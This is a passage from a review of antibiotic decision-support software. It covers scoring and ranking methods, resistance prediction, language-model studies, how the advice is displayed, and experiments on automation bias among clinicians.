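The drugs and the bacteria are the same in all three columns, but the order at benefit 3 is the reverse of the order at benefit 0.5. Drug B overtakes A when the benefit passes 0.8, and C overtakes B at about 2.1. Severity therefore changes which drug should come first. Software without information about severity must still rank the drugs using an assumed value, stated or not, and its first choice may be wrong for patients who are much more or less ill than that value implies.

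The ranks also don't show how close the options' scores are. At benefit 1, drug B ranks first by only 0.02. If its true coverage were 0.87 instead of 0.90, its score would be 0.77 and A would rank first. Few hospitals can estimate coverage that precisely. A physician who chose A because the patient had once reacted badly to B would give up only 0.02 in score. At benefit 3, choosing A over the top-ranked drug would give up 0.28, 14 times as much.

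TREAT, a decision-support system from the 2000s, makes this kind of calculation with real data. It uses the patient's findings and a causal probabilistic network (a set of linked probabilities) to identify the likely site of infection, the likely organisms and the drugs that should work against them locally. It then weighs the expected benefit of each treatment against its drawbacks, including side effects and future resistance.

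TREAT is one of the few systems tested in a randomised trial. *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* (Leibovici, Kariv and Paul, 2013) reports that it increased the share of patients given appropriate empirical therapy, shortened hospital stays and reduced the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics. The trial was too small to show a difference in deaths within a month. *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions* (Leibovici, Paul and colleagues) reports that the medical departments of two Israeli hospitals later began using TREAT, Beilinson in 2015 and Rambam in 2017.

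The weights are the weak point of any such system, because someone has to decide how much a case of kidney damage counts against a two-point gain in coverage, and no laboratory can measure that. In *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection using prescriber-informed prediction of treatment*, Howard, Green and colleagues (2026) object that earlier systems of this type fixed the weights inside the algorithm. They instead calculated weights by asking 49 British prescribers to rank fictional antibiotics that differed in toxicity, spectrum, risk of *C. difficile*, specificity for urinary infections, and availability as tablets or injections. Specificity for urinary infections counted most in a drug's favour, toxicity counted most against it, and price hardly mattered.

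Their formula multiplies the probability that the organism is susceptible by the sum of three terms:

value = probability of susceptibility × (predicted outcomes + drug characteristics + severity term)

The severity term applies only to drugs with an intravenous form, and it grows exponentially with severity. It is multiplied by 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20 at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the researchers' scale. Nitrofurantoin has no intravenous form, so it gains nothing from this term, however sick the patient is. For the sickest patients, the severity term outweighs the other two, and the intravenous drugs rank nearly in order of coverage.

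The top-ranked drug depended on which physicians' weights were used. Nitrofurantoin had the highest typical value with the weights of most specialties, but gentamicin ranked first with the weights of intensive care physicians and surgeons. Neither ranking is a mistake, because these physicians treat different patients. But if a general practitioner used software tuned by intensive care physicians, it would present the drug that best fits intensive care priorities as the best drug. The groups were small, with nine intensive care physicians and only five general practitioners.

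Howard and colleagues then tested the algorithm on past records of 336 emergency patients in Boston, all with a positive urine culture. Its first choice was active against the organism in 83.6% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the physicians' actual prescriptions, a difference that could be due to chance. But its first choice was both active and in the World Health Organization's "Access" group in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the physicians' prescriptions. The Access group contains mainly narrower antibiotics that promote less resistance.

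That comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. Nearly half the patients had no diagnosis code for a urinary infection, so some of the broad prescriptions may have been for a suspected infection elsewhere. The main analysis also did not distinguish bladder from kidney infections. Nitrofurantoin counted as a correct choice if the organism was susceptible in the laboratory, although physicians avoid the drug for kidney infections because it does not reach adequate levels in the kidney. The underlying predictions were also mediocre. Thirteen of the 15 models had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.80, and the ampicillin model had an AUROC of 0.61.

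The formula never gives a drug a value below zero, so the algorithm cannot show that treating a patient like Mary Johnson would do more harm than good. It ranks drugs on the assumption that someone has already decided to treat. A third of the patients in the simulation had no recorded symptoms that might suggest a urinary infection, but the algorithm produced a first choice for each of them.

### Predicting resistance and setting a cut-off

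A simpler approach estimates only the risk that the organism will resist each drug, and recommends a preferred drug if that risk is low enough. The inputs are mostly information about the patient, such as age, sex, and previous cultures, antibiotics and hospital stays. The patient's history helps predict resistance because resistant strains often return in the same person.

*Personal clinical history predicts antibiotic resistance of urinary tract infections* (Yelin, Snitser and colleagues, 2019) helped to establish the method. According to the review *Antimicrobial resistance crisis*, the study used ten years of data on 711,099 urinary infections in 315,047 people. In a test on a further year of past cases, its algorithms reduced the share of patients whose drug did not match their organism from over 8% to below 6%.

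A year later, *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* by Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues (2020) described an algorithm that uses such predictions to choose a drug for uncomplicated urinary infections. According to Medical Xpress' *New decision support tool can provide personalized antibiotic treatment recommendations* (2020), the algorithm would have reduced prescriptions of second-line antibiotics by 67% and of drugs the organism resisted by 18%.

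The cases in which the algorithm and the physicians disagreed are more informative. HealthDay reports that in 1,157 cases, the physician prescribed a second-line drug and the algorithm recommended a first-line one. The first-line drug would have worked in 1,066 of these cases (92%), but in the other 91 the organism was resistant to it. In 392 cases, physicians chose a first-line drug that did not work, and the algorithm recommended one that would have worked in 183 of them (47%). A physician who accepted all of the algorithm's advice would have avoided many mistakes but made some new ones.

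It is less clear how much of the benefit came from prediction. CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment* reports that 10.7% of the algorithm's recommendations were inappropriate, similar to the rate for the national treatment guidelines under ideal use. Some of the improvement over physicians may therefore come from applying a sensible policy consistently, which physicians could also do if they all followed the guidelines.

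As with the sepsis alerts, moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing* gives an example from a children's hospital in Cambodia, where the standard drug was ceftriaxone and the second-line alternative was typically a carbapenem, the class that includes meropenem. The researchers set the cut-off at a 21% predicted probability that ceftriaxone would fail. In their test data, this identified all 15 patients with resistant infections, but it also assigned the second-line drug to 14 of the 33 patients whom ceftriaxone would have cured.

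A cut-off contains a hidden judgement about harm. If p is the probability of resistance, switching to the broader drug makes sense when

p × harm of undertreatment > (1 − p) × harm of overtreatment

At a predicted risk of 0.21, the cut-off, the expected harms of undertreatment and overtreatment are equal, so undertreatment counts as 0.79 ÷ 0.21, or about 3.8, times as harmful. This assumes that the second-line drug always works and that the predicted probabilities are well calibrated. A physician might think 3.8 is far too low for a child in septic shock and too high for one with a mild infection, and one fixed cut-off cannot suit both. A trivial difference in predicted risk can also change the drug, since a patient at 20% gets ceftriaxone and one at 22% gets a carbapenem.

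Counting correct answers is a poor way to choose the cut-off, because it treats all errors as equal. *Machine learning for personalized antimicrobial susceptibility breakpoints* shows this for the dose of amoxicillin, which should be higher in complicated urinary infections. In a simulation, patients got the higher dose if the predicted probability of a complicated infection was above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.73 increased the share of patients on the correct dose from 26% to 31.9%, the highest share at any cut-off. Most of the other patients had bacteria that resisted amoxicillin at any dose. Slightly more patients got too low a dose at the higher cut-off, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to underdose a complicated infection than to overdose a simple one.

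Results elsewhere vary widely. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* (AlGain, Marra and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of machine learning in antibiotic decision support. One model predicted ciprofloxacin resistance and ESBL production in urinary infections with a sensitivity of about 93% but a specificity of only 31–45%.

Even a correct prediction of susceptibility does not show which drug is best. *Minimizing treatment-induced emergence of antibiotic resistance in bacterial infections* examined 136,047 urinary infections and 5,821 wound infections treated with drugs to which the bacteria were susceptible. Some of these infections came back resistant to the drug used, usually because a different strain had replaced the original. The risk was much higher if the patient had previously had an infection resistant to the same drug, up to four years earlier.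 A ranking based only on the current susceptibility result would not account for this risk.

Researchers also train and check these models mainly on infections that grew an organism, which excludes many patients. In the pilot study *A sepsis treatment algorithm to improve early antibiotic de-escalation*, only 34.6% of patients had a confirmed, relevant pathogen. For the other two-thirds, nobody could tell whether the algorithm's regimen or the physicians' would have covered the infection. The treating physicians did not see the algorithm's advice, so the pilot did not test how they would have used it.

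Resistance prediction has since moved into routine ordering systems. In the INSPIRE trials, which AlGain and colleagues include in their review, US hospitals were randomly assigned software that prompts physicians to use a narrower drug if the patient's estimated risk of resistant bacteria is low. This is more modest than ranking a full list of drugs, because the software only has to identify patients for whom the narrower drug is probably safe.

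### Learning from past treatment

Software can learn from what physicians did for similar patients instead of predicting resistance. In the simplest version, a model learns to predict which antibiotic a physician would have given. Schmiegel, Marchi and colleagues, in *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies*, tried this with records of 2,986 infections in patients with sepsis at a German intensive care unit between 2012 and 2023. The models, whose inputs included diagnoses, vital signs and blood values, predicted most of the therapies poorly.

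The main problem, which Schmiegel and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models learn prescribing habits, and the usual prescription may not be the best treatment. Better predictions would not have solved this. If a hospital overuses a broad-spectrum antibiotic, a model that imitated its prescribing perfectly would recommend it too, so a physician could not rely on the model to catch the department's usual errors.

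The records also lacked some of the information the physicians had. They did not show the suspected site of infection, so the researchers inferred it from diagnosis codes. They did not reliably show when sepsis began, so the researchers used the time of the first antibiotic. A model trained on such data therefore learns from physicians' choices without some of the information behind them.

Reinforcement learning looks for the sequence of treatments that leads to the best outcome, whether or not it was the usual one. The best-known example in sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), not antibiotics. The researchers sorted intensive care patients into groups with similar measurements and divided the doses into 25 combinations. Survival counted as a reward and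 death as a penalty. The algorithm then used past records to estimate which doses were most likely to lead to survival in each group. Mortality was lowest among patients whose physicians had happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

Critics questioned whether this result showed that the recommendations were better. The algorithm had not guided any patient's treatment, so the researchers had to estimate its effect from patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. There may be very few such patients. If physicians agree with the algorithm half the time and treatment involves ten decisions in a row, only about one patient in 1,000 would match throughout (0.5 to the power of 10). An estimate that gives most of its weight to such patients can change a lot depending on whether a few of them survive.

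Confounding is an equally serious problem. Physicians choose doses based on how the patient looks and how quickly the patient is getting worse, which the records capture only partly. If patients on low doses survive more often, they may have been less ill to begin with. The same problem would arise with antibiotics. Physicians give meropenem to their sickest patients, so patients die more often on meropenem than on a narrower drug, and an algorithm that could not account for the difference in illness would rank meropenem too low. Matching patients on recorded measurements reduces this error but cannot remove it. A randomised trial could remove it, because chance would decide which patients received the advice.

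### Language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generates text by predicting what is likely to follow a prompt. A physician can describe a case in ordinary words and ask for a regimen, alternatives and reasons, and no one has to build a separate model for each drug. But the order of the options comes from the generated text, usually without an explicit coverage estimate or cost, and it may change if the physician rewords the question or even repeats it. When the model is wrong, its answer is typically still fluent and well explained.

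Early results were poor. AlGain and colleagues found six studies of language models published up to October 2024. In one, ChatGPT's suggestions for bloodstream infections were appropriate and optimal in only about 35% of cases. In another, GPT-4 answered about 70% of true-or-false questions on infections correctly but only 37.5% of more complex ones, and it often recommended too much treatment. In a third, error rates on treatment questions ranged from 11% to 44% depending on the type of patient, and were highest for children. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. They do show that a model's accuracy on simple questions is weak evidence of how well it will handle complex ones.

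The more recent *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) used real patients. It compared an OpenAI model's recommendations with what physicians had prescribed in the first 24 hours of 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital. The researchers gave the model a structured summary of each case and of local resistance patterns. They ran it retrospectively, so the physicians never saw its advice.

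The main measure was whether a regimen broke a stewardship rule by including broad treatment without a documented reason. Broad treatment meant carbapenems, drugs against *Pseudomonas*, or drugs against methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA). The physicians' regimens broke a rule in 17.0% of admissions and the model's in 4.9%.

This measure favours the model in several ways. If the chart did not mention a risk factor, the researchers assumed that the patient did not have it. A physician who prescribed meropenem because the patient looked close to collapse would have broken the rule unless someone had written that down. The model and the rule both relied only on the written record. Some of the severity data may also have entered the chart after the physician decided. Following every rule also does not guarantee that a regimen covers the organism.

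The researchers could check coverage only in the 158 admissions with a usable culture result. The model's regimen was active against the organism in 110 of them (70%) and the physicians' in 97 (61%). This is encouraging because the model did at least as well while recommending fewer broad-spectrum drugs. But patients with a usable culture are not typical of the rest, and the study did not measure whether patients would have recovered faster on the model's regimens.

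The model's and physicians' regimens were identical in only 57 of the 493 admissions and had no antibiotic in common in 345. If physicians had seen the model's advice, they would have had to resolve a disagreement in most cases, usually before a culture result could show which regimen was right. Among the 158 patients with a usable culture, switching to the model's regimen would have gained coverage for 23 and lost it for 10.

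## One regimen or a ranked list: how the advice is shown

After software ranks the options, its developer has to decide how much of the ranking to show. Arkstone could have printed only nitrofurantoin on Mary Johnson's report, listed all four regimens in equal type, or sent her physician an order ready to sign. The ranking would be the same in each case, but the display would change how much information the physician had for checking it and how much work it took to prescribe something else.

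| Display | What the physician sees | What stays out of sight | Work needed to choose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regimen alone | Drug, dose, route and duration | All alternatives, and how close they came | Look up another drug and its dose elsewhere |
| One regimen in large type, alternatives below | The first choice and a few others | The margin between them, and the rejected drugs | Read further down and decide which alternative fits |
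| Ranked list with scores | The order and the gaps between scores | Whatever the score does not count, and often its uncertainty | Pick another line |
| Drug properties side by side | Advantages and drawbacks of each drug | Properties that nobody has established | Weigh the properties |
| Pre-filled order | An order ready to sign | Usually the whole comparison | Change or delete the order and enter a new one |

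### Margins, missing inputs and rejected drugs

A physician who sees only one regimen can check it for obvious problems, such as an allergy or poor kidney function, but she cannot tell whether another drug scored nearly as high. In the invented scoring example, drug B once scored only 0.02 higher than drug A, but shown alone it would look like the clear choice.

OneChoice lists alternatives but does not print an overall score for each regimen, so the physician still cannot see the margin between them. It also does not show rejected drugs. Arkstone says the software removes options that conflict with the patient's recorded allergies. This is a sensible safeguard, but allergy records are often wrong. The physician may know that a recorded "penicillin allergy" was really a childhood stomach upset, but she cannot see which drug the software removed because of it. Physicians can scan a QR code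 on each report to open an interactive version with more explanation and references.

A ranked list with scores shows how much the options differ. *A Risk-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Patient-Specific Antimicrobial Therapy (iBiogram)* describes a prototype that lists treatments of one to three drugs with the predicted coverage of each. The user can switch the display from coverage to remaining risk. The choice matters because coverage of 97% and 94% looks almost equal, while a remaining risk of 3% and 6% looks like a twofold difference. The predicted coverage does not account for allergy, drug interactions, route or cost, which the developers leave to the physician, so the top-ranked treatment may be one that the patient cannot take.

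### Pre-filled orders

Hospitals can go further and preselect the preferred choice in the ordering system. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, distinguishes defaults from active choices. A default is a preselected option that the physician may change. In an active choice, the system prompts the physician to decide but selects nothing. An order set is a ready-made group of orders for one diagnosis.

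Defaults can strongly affect what physicians prescribe. When one health system made generic drugs the default in its electronic records, generic prescribing rose from 75% to 98%, according to *Nudge Units* (2018), although physicians could still order the brand-name drug. The figure only compares prescribing before and after the change. Most physicians also had little reason to object, because a generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand. They would have more reasons to object to a default antibiotic, so the effect might well be smaller.

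A default also suits some patients better than others. *Nudge Units* gives the example of a shorter default duration for opioid prescriptions, which may make sense for acute pain in an emergency department but not for chronic pain. Similarly, a pre-filled order for five days of nitrofurantoin would suit a simple bladder infection, but a physician who signed it unchanged for a kidney infection would prescribe the wrong drug, probably for the wrong duration.

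The effort needed to choose another treatment can matter as much as the wording of the advice. 2 Minute Medicine's *Behavioral interventions reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescription* describes a trial, with 248 clinicians in 47 US primary care practices, of ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotics for respiratory infections. In some practices a pop-up window suggested alternatives, and in others clinicians had to write a note justifying the antibiotic. PSQH's *Nudge Helps Practices with Antibiotics* (2016) reports that the written justification was the most successful measure. The requirement was useful because the antibiotics were mostly a mistake. But if software required a written reason whenever a physician departed from its first choice, the added effort would probably deter some correct departures too.

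### AntibioHelp

AntibioHelp, a French program for general practitioners (GPs), displays the properties of each drug. Its developers describe the screens in *AntibioHelp an innovative clinical decision support system*, from the Alliance for the Prudent Use of Antibiotics. The GP selects the disease and the type of patient. If the guideline calls for an antibiotic, a later screen shows the drugs in columns, with suitable ones on the left and unsuitable ones on the right. Green boxes mark advantages, such as a narrow spectrum, and orange boxes mark drawbacks, such as serious side effects. The taller the box, the more weight the property has. The developers estimated these weights with a program that learned from guidelines and experts' knowledge of the drugs.

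For a woman with a simple bladder infection, 12 antibiotics appear on the left. Fosfomycin has the most green and the least orange, and its column header shows that the guideline ranks it first. The display does include some ranking, then, but it puts the reasons next to the rank. If the woman has recently taken a fluoroquinolone, the GP can grey out that class and compare the six suitable drugs that remain. This lets the GP adapt the advice to a patient the guideline does not cover, which a single printed regimen does not allow. One weakness is that an unknown property gets no box, so a drug that might have a drawback looks the same as a drug without it.

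Tsopra, Sedki and colleagues (2019), in *Helping GPs to extrapolate guideline recommendations to patients*, tested the display in a crossover study with 64 GPs, who answered written cases with the guideline's recommendations alone and with AntibioHelp's explanations added. Where the guideline had no explicit recommendation for the patient, AntibioHelp reduced the GPs' error rate by 41% and raised their confidence by 8%. It had no significant effect where the guideline did have an explicit recommendation. The GPs spent 9 to 22 seconds longer with the display.

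These results make sense together, because a GP who has an explicit recommendation can follow it and gains little from a chart of properties. Without one, the GP has to work out which drug the experts would probably have chosen, and the chart shows what they consider important. The gain is encouraging because a ready-made answer is most likely to be unsuitable for patients who do not fit the guideline. But the study used written cases, and the people who built the program ran it. Both conditions included the guideline's recommendations, so the experiment tested the value of adding reasons, not whether GPs do better with several options than with one.

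GPs also need to see the reasons for a recommendation so that they can judge whether it is meant to improve care or to save money. *A Web Interface for Antibiotic Prescription Recommendations in Primary Care* cites evidence that GPs distrust the guidelines and suspect that the motive is saving money.

However, more explanation does not always help. *Comments by Microbiologists for Interpreting Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* reports a randomised trial in which young GPs read laboratory reports for written cases of urinary infection, some with a microbiologist's comment on how to interpret the results. The comments did not make the GPs' choices more appropriate overall. They also had no clear effect on how often the GPs departed from the first-line regimen (odds ratio 0.94, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.86–1.01) or used broad-spectrum drugs (0.92; 0.68–1.24).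 These GPs already used decision-support software extensively, which may have left little for the comments to add. Even so, the result gives developers reason to doubt that explanatory text, like the boxes on Mary Johnson's report, will correct a misreading of the first line.

### Partial agreement in intensive care

The study closest to a direct comparison of one recommendation with several concerns fluids and vasopressors in sepsis care. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician using records of 18,143 patients. They noticed that the model often gave several treatments similar values, with no strong favorite. Showing only the top choice would have hidden this, so they also designed a chart of alternatives.

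They then asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from past records. Each clinician saw the displays in this order, with a different patient each time:

- No advice.
- One recommendation in words.
- The recommendation with a chart of the measurements that had led the model to group this patient with others.
- The recommendation with five treatments ranked by the model's score, in colours that showed how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

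The researchers deliberately chose moments when the model disagreed with common practice. They also simplified the decision about each treatment to three options, which were to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

The display made little difference to the clinicians' choices. They chose the same treatment as the model in 10 of 24 decisions (about 42%) whichever form the advice took, compared with 8 of 24 (33%) without advice. They rated the model as more useful when it came with an explanation than as bare text. They also rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale with the ranked alternatives than with no advice, probably because the evidence gave them more to consider. Having more to consider may be a benefit when a patient's treatment is uncertain.

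With only 24 decisions per display, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. All the clinicians also saw the displays in the same order, so the effect of the format is hard to separate from their growing familiarity with the software.

Concordance also fails to capture much of what clinicians did with the advice. Seven clinicians never let it influence them. Three either accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve sometimes took part of the advice and changed or postponed the rest, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. Of these twelve clinicians' 36 decisions, half were not influenced by the advice, and in another six they accepted it whole. One clinician who already wanted to give fluids was glad to take the exact amount from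 the model because it was one less decision to make. Another thought a small dose of vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Clinicians were more willing to follow surprising advice when the patient seemed stable.

A careful physician should negotiate with advice, but doing so can produce treatments that nobody has evaluated. The model estimated the value of fluids and vasopressors together, so the estimate does not apply to either one alone. The same problem can occur with antibiotics. One of Mary Johnson's alternatives is levofloxacin with linezolid, and the linezolid is probably there to cover *Enterococcus faecium*. A physician who kept the levofloxacin and dropped the linezolid would partly agree with the report but might leave that organism untreated. Developers could reduce this risk by printing what each drug in a combination is for.

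The popularity colours also influenced at least one clinician, who had wanted to restart vasopressors but chose fluids after seeing how few colleagues had restarted them for similar patients. Others found the colours reassuring, while some worried that they would steer novices towards common mistakes. The chart could not show whether a treatment was popular because it worked or because it was a habit.

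Advice sometimes seemed to unsettle clinicians without persuading them. Their decisions matched the choice of most senior physicians in the study 63% of the time without advice and 50% of the time with it. Of the 36 advised decisions that differed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the model's advice. These differences were not statistically significant.

Eleven clinicians also said they would examine the patient before deciding, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The model lacked this information, and none of the displays could make up for that.

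### Interfaces for language models

A language model's reply usually contains a recommendation, reasons and alternatives, but physicians may read only part of it. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use such models on difficult cases, including one that required replacing vancomycin in a lung transplant patient with pneumonia, poor kidney function and a severe penicillin allergy. In 70% of the encounters, the clinicians skimmed the reply for a drug name, a number or a sign that their plan was acceptable. One stopped reading once the dose appeared. If the alternatives come in the fourth paragraph, many physicians will see only one recommendation.

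Ranked answers often annoyed clinicians. After scrolling through a list of diagnoses from "most likely" to "rare but possible", one clinician asked which diagnosis the model would act on. Another found a confidence of 63% useless because it did not correspond to any decision she made.

Five of the 12 clinicians also reviewed 14 visual designs for the advice. They preferred to see all the factors at once, in tables, cards or scores, and disliked having to zoom or click. They also liked a graph that showed why the software had ruled drugs out, for example because a drug does not work well in the lung. The design with the most favourable reactions was a dashboard that gave linezolid a match score of 99, even though the same clinicians objected to percentages. Perhaps they disliked figures such as 63 because these show doubt, which a score of 99 does not. If so, choosing displays by what physicians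 like will tend to favour those that conceal uncertainty.

The same dashboard had a more useful feature, a switch between "safety first" and "coverage first". A physician who saw the ranking change would learn that the top choice depends on a value judgement, which few other displays show. However, the study measured opinions and behaviour in a small group, not whether any design led to better prescriptions.

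Writing a note before seeing an answer also seemed to affect how clinicians checked it. The later participants had to summarise the case and their question in a note to a specialist, then give that note to the model. They checked more carefully than the earlier, unguided group whether the reply addressed the main problem. The note may not be the only explanation, since the two groups were made up of different people.

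A short answer did very well in a simulation from the same year. Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, tested a language model that searches a hospital's own guidelines and gives a brief answer with links to the source. They randomly assigned 45 doctors, pharmacists and nurses to this tool, an ordinary guideline app or the guidelines as PDF files:

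| Tool | Prescriptions without error | Median confidence (0–100) | Median mental demand (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 15 of 15 | 94 | 14 |
| Guideline app | 9 of 15 | 68 | 36 |
| PDF guidelines | 7 of 15 | 72 | 37 |

Most mistakes with the PDF guidelines were in the dose or duration, often because the participant had misread a complicated flowchart. Showing the complete regimen in a few lines prevents such mistakes.

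Waldock and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons, but Fisher's exact test, which they used, gives p-values on these counts of about 0.002 against the PDF files and 0.02 against the app. Fifteen correct prescriptions out of fifteen are also compatible with a true error rate of nearly 20%. The researchers counted a prescription as correct if it followed the hospital's guideline, which was also the tool's source, so the test mainly measured whether participants could find the right passage. The tool made no recorded errors, so the study cannot show whether participants would have been as confident in a wrong answer.

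### Has anyone tested the format by itself?

No published experiment appears to have compared what physicians prescribe when the same antibiotic advice is shown as a single regimen and as a ranked list. Waldock and colleagues changed the whole tool, including how participants searched the guidelines. Sivaraman and colleagues varied the format, but not for antibiotics and not in random order.

Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2014) studied layout more directly in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set*, using written cases to examine whether the grouping of items in an ordinary order menu affects prescribing. They started from the premise that seemingly harmless menu designs can influence decisions for better or worse. Burgess, Jones and Morgan (2014) connect this work to practices such as antibiotic use in *Capsule Commentary on Tannenbaum et al*. But a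 menu only lists what a physician can order. Software that names a preferred regimen for a particular patient may influence physicians more, or less if they distrust it.

Researchers could test the formats properly without much difficulty by randomly assigning physicians to see one regimen, one regimen with alternatives, or a scored list, with identical drugs, doses and reasons. The test would need to include some wrong advice, because a format that makes correct advice easier to follow could do the same for wrong advice.

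### The case for and against one recommendation

A single recommended regimen is quick to read and clear. Arkstone promises "No more guesswork" and "No more lookup tools", and the clinicians whom Rahdari and colleagues observed would probably approve. A physician treating septic shock has little time to compare 12 drugs. A physician in a nursing home may have time but lack the specialist knowledge to decide how much kidney toxicity should count against a small gain in coverage, so a long list would leave them with the problem the software was supposed to solve.

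Some cases also have one right answer, or close to it. If the patient has a simple infection, the organism is susceptible and the guideline names a first-line drug, extra options mostly add chances for error. AntibioHelp had no significant effect where an explicit recommendation existed, which fits this view.

The main argument against a single recommendation is that it gives the physician nothing to compare it with. *What rationale do GPs use to choose a particular antibiotic* describes how GPs often think of a drug quickly from experience and then check it, for example by asking whether fosfomycin is contraindicated in the patient. A printed regimen can easily replace the drug the GP would have thought of. The GP may still catch an allergy when checking the regimen, but that check will not show whether another drug would be better.

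A single recommendation can also suggest more certainty than there is. Showing only one answer would have hidden the specialists' disagreement over penicillin in the MYCIN evaluation. For Mary Johnson, no laboratory result on the page settles even the diagnosis.

The better design therefore depends on the case. For a routine infection with a clear first-line drug, one complete regimen in large type is probably best. When the first choice is only slightly better than the next, or an important input is missing, the report should also name the closest alternative and state what would make it the better choice, such as fever or flank pain in a patient who seems to have a bladder infection. Both should be on the first screen, since many physicians will not read further. The number of options shown can also affect whether US regulators treat the software as a medical device.

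## What happens when the advice is wrong: experiments on automation bias

Several research teams have deliberately given clinicians wrong advice to see whether they would notice. The results differ widely, partly because the advice was wrong in different ways. British prescribers mostly ignored wrong advice about antibiotics, while Australian medical students missed more than three-quarters of dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to flag them.

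### Three routes to error

People who are given advice may search less for evidence themselves. A physician choosing a drug for Mary Johnson without a recommendation would probably look up Johnson's kidney function. With nitrofurantoin already at the top of the page, the physician may not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people who followed wrong advice had looked at less of the information that could have shown that it was wrong. But other people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". So a physician who has opened the laboratory pages has not necessarily checked the recommendation.

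Advice can also anchor judgement, meaning that the first answer a person sees pulls later ones towards it. A physician who would have treated for 14 days may settle on 7 after reading a recommendation of 5. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to a language model if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect was clearer in experienced clinicians than the researchers had expected. Mary Johnson's report gives the regimen before the laboratory's own pages, so her physician would normally see the recommendation first.

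The absence of a warning can reassure a physician. If a report gives no reduced dose for Mary Johnson's kidneys, her physician may think that someone has checked them, when the report's advice is simply based on normal kidney function. Missing a problem that the software did not flag is called an omission error, as opposed to a commission error, which is following wrong advice.

### Time pressure, workload, expertise and past accuracy

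Time pressure probably affects the search for evidence most, because checking takes time and a deteriorating patient may need treatment immediately. Imperial College London's *Understanding antimicrobial resistance* describes how this urgency often leads hospital doctors to prescribe before the full data are available. A hurried physician also has less time to move away from an anchor or to wonder why no warning has appeared. These effects are plausible, but none of the experiments below varied time pressure.

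Workload has a less certain effect. Automation bias did not increase when Lyell and colleagues interrupted their participants or gave them longer cases, although a single interruption is much milder than a night shift with 30 patients. By contrast, they describe a prevailing view among human-factors researchers that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. If so, a busy physician should be especially likely to miss an unflagged problem, because nothing on the screen draws her attention to it.

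Experts usually have a regimen in mind already, so the advice anchors them less. They also know which warnings to expect, so they can more easily notice when one is missing. Junior doctors have less to compare the advice with. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals interviewed were concerned about confident AI errors, and a consultant surgeon feared that a junior might not feel able to question one. However, Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, so expertise may replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

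Past accuracy probably strengthens all three routes. A physician who checks every recommendation will find an error fairly often if one in 20 is wrong, but if only one in 200 is wrong, she may check for months without finding any, and checking will start to feel like a waste of time. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, draws a parallel with aviation, where crashes continued despite autopilots, partly because crews became complacent.

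### The Imperial study of antibiotic switching

The most relevant experiment on antibiotics is *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, which researchers at Imperial College London published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. It examined the switch from intravenous to oral treatment rather than the choice of drug. Timely switching can shorten hospital stays and reduce catheter-related infections, but according to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, 19% of patients in England stay on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria for switching.

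The researchers recruited 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals through personal contacts and the British Infection Association's mailing list. Twenty-six were consultants and 14 specialised in infectious diseases. Each read 12 vignettes (short written cases) about patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each patient was suitable for oral treatment. For each vignette, one group saw only the standard information, which included the patient's data and a national decision aid. The other group also saw recommendations from an AI model and from a program that applied the guidelines, with optional pages of explanation.

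In some vignettes, the AI's recommendation was wrong according to the researchers' answer key. The clinicians often recognised this and ignored the advice. The two groups made similar decisions on most vignettes, and both took about two and a half minutes per case.

The clearest exception was a patient for whom both the AI and the guideline program recommended staying on intravenous treatment. Most clinicians who saw this advice followed it, whereas most who didn't see it chose to switch. The reported odds ratio for switching was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.03–0.50; p = 0.0031), which means that advice cut the odds to about an eighth. These figures exactly match a single vignette with 21 clinicians in each group, of whom 16 switched without advice and 6 with it (or 15 and 5). Advice therefore seems to have changed the decision of nearly half the group. It also made switching less likely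 across all 504 decisions.

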